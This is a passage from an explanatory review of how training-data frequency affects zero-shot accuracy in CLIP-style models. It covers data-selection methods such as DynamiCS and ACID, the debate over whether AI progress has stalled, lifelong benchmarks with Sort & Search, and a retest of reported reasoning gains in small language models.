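DynamiCS also helps separate rarity from difficulty, because it changes how often a model is trained on certain images while the test stays the same. On CUB-200, a test of 200 bird species, accuracy rose from 50.7% with random selection to 65.2% with DynamiCS, for the same amount of training. The species look equally alike in both cases, so a good part of the low score under random selection must have come from how rarely the model was trained on them.

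By contrast, DynamiCS did worse than random selection on Stanford Cars, which also tests a fine distinction, the make, model and year of a car. It scored 74.7%, compared with 83.7% for random selection, probably because photographs of cars form large clusters, which DynamiCS reduces. Fine distinctions are therefore not always hard for CLIP, and a model can lose accuracy on them when it is trained on fewer examples.

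Aircraft variants seem more likely to be inherently hard to recognize. Accuracy on 100 of them rose only from 10.1% to 14.2%. MetaCLIP, a fully trained model, scored highest on this test in Liang and colleagues' comparison, at just 28.4%. Variants of one airliner may differ only in length or in the number of doors. Perhaps the captions also rarely name the exact variant, in which case showing the images more often would not teach the model the names.

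### Selecting data with a larger model

Another method from Udandarao's work selects examples by how useful they are to the model at that point in training, regardless of the concepts they contain. Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models*, used it to train models small enough to run on devices such as phones. The usual way to train such models is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher".

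Their method, ACID, uses the large model only to choose the training data. Like concept-aware sampling, it begins with a large random draw and keeps a part of it. Both models process the draw, and each gets a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model does at matching images with their captions. The score is

learnability = student's loss − large model's loss

Suppose the student has a loss of 3.0 on a clear photograph of a tench and the large model has a loss of 0.5. The score is 2.5, so the pair is likely to enter the batch. If the caption is wrong, both models might have a loss of about 3, and the score is close to zero. The score is also close to zero for a picture that both models already match easily. The method fills the batch in several rounds because the loss for one pair depends on the other pairs in the batch.

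A simpler version uses only the large model's loss, selecting each pair with a chance proportional to the probability that the large model gives to the correct caption. A pair with a probability of 0.9 enters the batch nine times as often as one with 0.1. The researchers showed mathematically that this is a form of distillation, since the large model's probabilities determine how much each example counts. Earlier work had mostly selected examples with a model no larger than the student, on the assumption that a larger one would choose examples the student could not learn.

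ACID did better than standard distillation across the model sizes, datasets and training budgets in the study. ACED, which combines the two methods, did better still and set new best results across 27 classification and retrieval tests. Its models needed up to 11% less computation to run than earlier ones.

This reduces the resources needed to train a good small model, but the large model must already have learned from a large dataset. The method may not help with rare concepts. If the large model never learned to recognize a particular warbler, its loss on pictures of that bird will be high, and the method will treat them much like pictures with wrong captions. Ghosh and colleagues could not compare their own method with ACID because ACID's code is not public.

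### Adding concepts after pretraining

A developer can also wait until they notice a gap and then train the model further on what it lacks, but the model may lose some of its old skills. Roth, Udandarao and colleagues studied this in *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (2024) for updates of moderate size, such as a new set of bird species or a new type of medical image. Such updates are too large to make by correcting single facts and too small to justify retraining from scratch.

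The researchers assembled 63 datasets, including photographs, sketches, satellite images and medical scans, and trained models on them in a long sequence of updates. Two of the datasets consist of generated pictures of obscure animals and objects, to represent the long tail. Each update used a fixed amount of computation but could reuse any earlier data, because storage costs less than computation. The researchers then measured what the models had learned and how well they still performed on tests outside the new material.

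Models given ordinary further training learned the new material well but forgot more of the old. Models trained with methods that change only a small set of parameters, or that penalize changes to important ones, forgot less but also learned less. The best compromise was to train normally and then merge the weights of different versions of the model. Roth and colleagues also recommended planning the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) across the whole series of updates. Mixing in data from earlier updates mattered more than mixing in the original pretraining data. Larger models learned new material with less forgetting, even with the same amount of computation.

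Such updates can use small, carefully labelled datasets, such as the CUB-200 training set, which has about 30 photographs per species. But someone has to notice the gap and collect the images. Also, a model trained on labelled examples of a species no longer recognizes it zero-shot, even in the looser sense of the term.

### Fewer examples, or more repetitions?

DynamiCS makes accuracy depend less on how often a concept appears in the training data. Liang and colleagues grouped ImageNet's classes by how often they appeared in LAION-400M's captions and compared DynamiCS with RECLIP, a method that saves computation by training on small images. DynamiCS was more accurate on the rare classes and almost as accurate on the common ones, with half as many training samples.

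This may not mean that the model learns more from each example. The counts in such a plot refer to the dataset, but DynamiCS shows rare images more often than their share of the dataset would suggest. If accuracy depends on how many times a model sees a concept during training, the original log-linear trend could still hold, with the rare concepts further along it. One way to test this would be to compare training on 1,000 different pictures of a tench, each shown once, with training on 100 pictures shown ten times each. None of these studies made that comparison.

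The distinction matters less to someone building a dataset. DynamiCS and concept-aware sampling both improve results on rare concepts using existing images, so they reduce the number of images someone has to collect for a given accuracy. They do this mainly by giving rare concepts a larger share of training, which can worsen results on other concepts, as the drop on cars shows. Neither method can help with a concept that has no images.

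## What the paper was taken to show about AI progress

Udandarao and colleagues posted their paper online in April 2024. Within weeks it had become part of a larger argument about whether AI would keep improving.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote about it that month in a post called *Breaking news: Scaling will never get us to AGI*. Scaling means building larger models and training them on more data with more computing power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Marcus had argued since 1998 that neural networks do well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it, and he took the new result as support. He wrote that models "can generalize to some degree, but not enough", and expected them to keep failing on unusual cases, as driverless cars had.

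By May 9, Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, had released a video called *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?* (2024), in which Mike Pound of the University of Nottingham discussed the paper. The video's description mentions "diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models". This is slightly inaccurate, because the paper is about the amount of data, and Udandarao and colleagues left the effect of model size open. The user barsoap, who posted the video to the discussion site Lemmy, made the same correction there. One reader in that thread called the current generation of models a dead end. Another replied that the result applied only to current techniques.

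Udandarao and colleagues concluded that the key to zero-shot generalization in large-scale training had yet to be found. This was a claim about existing methods, and they did not forecast a halt in AI progress. They expected the same inefficiency in vision-language models of any design, although they had tested only CLIP, two variants of its training method and image generators. In their NeurIPS talk, they listed the implications for scaling laws as an open question. They advised other researchers to accept that the web is long-tailed and to look for better ways of selecting data and training on it.

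Udandarao also discussed the paper with Voxel51, a company that makes software for image datasets. The resulting article, *The NeurIPS 2024 Preshow* (2024), is about data-hungry training and possible remedies, and does not mention AI having peaked. One sentence in the article gets the result backwards by claiming that a higher concept frequency "exponentially boosts" performance, when each added example helps less than the last.

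### Would progress stall for lack of data?

The argument for a coming stall has three steps:

1. Each further gain of the same size takes several times as much data as the last.
2. Sooner or later, there will not be enough data.
3. Progress will then stall unless researchers find new methods.

Marcus made all three points, but his conclusion was about reaching AGI. He did not write that AI had already peaked.

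The need for ever more data was familiar before 2024. Researchers had found by 2020 that a language model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting text, falls as a power of the amount of data:

*L* = (*D*₀/*D*)^α

Here *D* is the amount of data, and *D*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. If α is 0.1, ten times as much data multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Cutting the loss by another 21% takes ten times as much data again. Developers knew this and kept scaling. Udandarao and colleagues added a measurement for individual concepts. They also cited studies in which careful pruning of the data made errors fall faster than a power law, so the amount of data needed for each gain is not fixed.

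A modest benchmark gain can also matter more than it first seems. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many people scoffed at GPT-3 in 2020 because it was over 100 times as large as GPT-2 but scored only moderately higher. A descendant of GPT-3 powered the first version of ChatGPT two years later.

An exponential need for data does not slow progress while the supply is growing exponentially too. If a concept's frequency starts at *f*₀ and grows by a factor *g* each year, the log-linear formula gives, after *t* years,

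*p* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *f*₀ + (*b* log₁₀ *g*) *t*

If performance rises *b* points with each tenfold increase in data, and the data grows by a factor of *g* each year, performance rises by a steady *b* log₁₀ *g* points a year. LAION-2B, from 2022, has roughly 700 times as many image-caption pairs as CC-3M, from 2018. At six points per tenfold increase, that growth would add about 17 points, or about four a year.

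Such growth has to end eventually, if only because of the cost. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "At some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down." The amount of human writing and photographs on the web is also finite. Examples of rare concepts are already scarce, since a bird that is rare in one web dataset tends to be rare in the others.

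Synthetic data is one way around the shortage, but it did poorly in the 2024 results. A ViT-B-16 model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs scored about 9% on Let It Wag!, compared with 39% for the same design trained on the much larger LAION-400M. Synthetic images are also limited to what the generator can draw, which may not include rare subjects such as the Chuck-will's-widow.

Mathematics and programming are more promising, because a computer can often check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. Nobody has to write out a solution to each problem, so the supply of human text matters less.

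A model can also do better by working longer on each question. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and published a chart showing that scores on a technical benchmark rose with more training and with more computation at answer time. Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker may be an extreme case. OpenAI's chart plots computation on a logarithmic scale, so returns diminish here too. Developers also pay for longer reasoning on every question, whereas they pay for a training run once.

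Skeptics accepted that these methods raised test scores but doubted that they made models much more useful. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport, a computer scientist, compared them to tuning up cars the industry had already built. Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find 2025's models much more useful than 2024's.

Recognizing concepts is also different from general ability. The 2024 paper measured whether models could name, find or draw things. A model that has never learned to recognize Cassin's finch may still write good software, and it may be able to identify the bird from a field guide's description. The best reply is Marcus's point about unusual cases, because events that are individually rare can together make a system unreliable. If a model has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of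 the time.

### Facts and reasoning in language models

CLIP cannot hold a conversation or work through a proof, so a forecast about chatbots needs evidence from language models. Some evidence already existed for factual questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents relevant to each of a large set of factual questions. Models were more likely to answer a question correctly when it had more relevant documents. This is to be expected, because a model cannot deduce a fact like a stranger's date of birth from general principles and must either have read it or look it up.

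Early evidence suggested that frequency affects language models even in reasoning, where it should matter less because a method learned on some problems also works on others. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their training data, although a program that had learned the rule for addition would do equally well with rare ones. McCoy and colleagues later found that models are more reliable on tasks, questions and answers that are more probable given their training data.

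In *The Coverage Principle* (2025), Chang, Park and colleagues argued that, in problems with several steps, a model relying on pattern matching can safely swap one fragment for another only if the two have led to identical results in the same contexts. Training models to write out their intermediate steps reduced the data they needed, since it turned a long problem into a chain of short ones. But when one input could affect the answer by more than one route, as often happens in planning, the models still needed training data covering nearly every possible combination.

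Other results are more hopeful. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) tested standard neural networks on tasks made by chaining simple operations. Ten operations in chains of four, for example, give 10,000 possible tasks. Networks trained on only some of the tasks learned to solve the others as the data and the networks grew. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and the diversity of the data separately for vision models. They found that diversity, rather than amount, helped the models with new combinations.

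Recall of a fact depends fairly closely on how often it appears in the training data, while reasoning depends more on whether the training examples cover enough different combinations. The later studies used controlled tasks, and it is uncertain how far their findings apply to the largest models.

### AI progress since 2024

In a late 2025 post, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, Marcus declared himself vindicated. He pointed to doubts leading researchers expressed at NeurIPS and to studies finding that most companies saw little return from generative AI.

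AI systems nevertheless improved a good deal after the 2024 paper appeared. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving four of the six problems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later, a version of the company's Gemini model earned a gold-medal score by solving five of the six problems from their ordinary text within the contest's time limit.

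Models also became able to complete longer software tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR estimates that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, could complete tasks of under ten minutes about half the time, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could do the same with tasks of over two hours. The tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were much shorter, which supports some of what the skeptics said about reliability.

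These gains refute the claim that AI had already peaked when the paper appeared, but not the log-linear trend, which compares common and rare concepts within one model. A better method can raise a model's scores on both without narrowing the gap between them, much as larger CLIP models scored higher with almost the same slope. Researchers would have to count concepts in the training data of today's leading models to find out whether the trend holds for them, and the companies do not publish that data.

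The results also don't settle Marcus's narrower claim that scaling alone will not lead to AGI. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed to the progress since 2024, and people disagree about whether these are new methods or another form of scaling.

### Lifelong benchmarks

Any judgment about whether progress has stalled depends on benchmarks, which become less reliable over time. Researchers tune their models to a popular benchmark until a high score no longer reflects the ability it was meant to measure. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress*, proposed "lifelong" benchmarks, which keep growing as researchers add new test images. They built two, Lifelong-CIFAR10 with 1.69 million images and Lifelong-ImageNet with 1.98 million. The drawback is that evaluation takes a long time. Running about 31,000 models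 on the first takes roughly 140 days on one GPU, and running 167 models on the second takes another 40.

Their solution, Sort & Search, borrows from computerized exams such as the GRE, which can estimate a person's ability from a small part of a large pool of questions. It first sorts the images from easy to hard by how many earlier models classified each one correctly. It then tests a new model on a few images spaced evenly along this ranking and searches for the best cut-off point, predicting that the model will get every easier image right and every harder one wrong.

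Suppose the new model sees ten images, from easiest to hardest, and gets these results:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The running total goes up by one for each right answer and down by one for each wrong one. It peaks at the sixth image, so the method predicts success on the easiest 60% of the benchmark. This cut-off gets two of the ten results wrong, fewer than any other cut-off.

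Sort & Search cut the total compute from 180 GPU-days to 5 GPU-hours, a roughly 860-fold reduction that the researchers rounded to 1,000. With 100 test images per model, its predictions were wrong for 15% to 17% of the images. Researchers can also place a new image in the ranking by testing it on a few models instead of all of them.

Prabhu and colleagues wanted predictions for each image because a predicted average can be right by accident. If a model gets only the last three of six images right, a prediction that it gets only the first three right gives the correct average but is wrong about every image.

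The method's main weakness is that it uses a single ranking, although what is hard varies between models. DynamiCS, for instance, made CLIP better at birds and worse at cars, and no single cut-off can represent both changes. Prabhu and colleagues concluded that better predictions would require going beyond one ranking, since their search for the cut-off was already optimal.

### Which gains in reasoning held up

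Small benchmarks take little compute to run, but chance has a large effect on their scores. Udandarao helped conceive *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which studied this problem in mathematics, where many groups were reporting gains from reinforcement learning. The study retested small open models, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. One popular test, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Models choose their words partly at random, and on small tests like this one, scores from repeated runs of the same model had a standard deviation of 5 points or more. Running the same model on different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. Even so, many evaluations relied on a single run.

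The researchers ran every model with the same software and hardware, chose the best settings for each, and averaged ten runs on AIME'24 and AIME'25. The table compares six models with the models their developers started from.

| Model | Further training | AIME'24, before | AIME'24, after | AIME'25, before | AIME'25, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 28.9% | 22.3% | 21.3% |
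| Open-RS2 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 31.3% | 22.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 29.7% | 22.3% | 24.7% |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 28.7% | 37.0% | 22.3% | 30.3% |
| OpenThinker | Worked solutions | 12.3% | 30.5% | 7.3% | 26.0% |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests. In the retest, the gains on AIME'24 were between 0.2 and 2.6 points, and none was statistically significant. DeepScaleR's gain of about 8 points held up on both tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspected that FastCuRL had overfitted to AIME'24, because it gained less on the 2025 problems. However, its scores are not far below DeepScaleR's.

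OpenThinker learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, and gained over 18 points on each test. Other models trained on worked solutions also held up well. The exception was OpenThinker2, which beat OpenThinker on both AIME tests but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH500, a test missing from its developers' announcement.

Reinforcement learning did more for models that had not already learned to reason from a larger model. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, but ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the same model to 82.9%. Only Open Reasoner Zero clearly beat its instruction-tuned counterpart, on five of the six tests.

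Hochlehnert and colleagues also counted how often a model solved a problem at least once in several tries. On AIME'24, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model shrank from 9 points with one try to almost zero with ten. Its training seems to have made it more consistent on problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally. For s1.1, another model trained on worked solutions, the lead grew from about 6 points with one try to 13.5 with ten, so it had also learned to solve problems that its starting model rarely or never got right.
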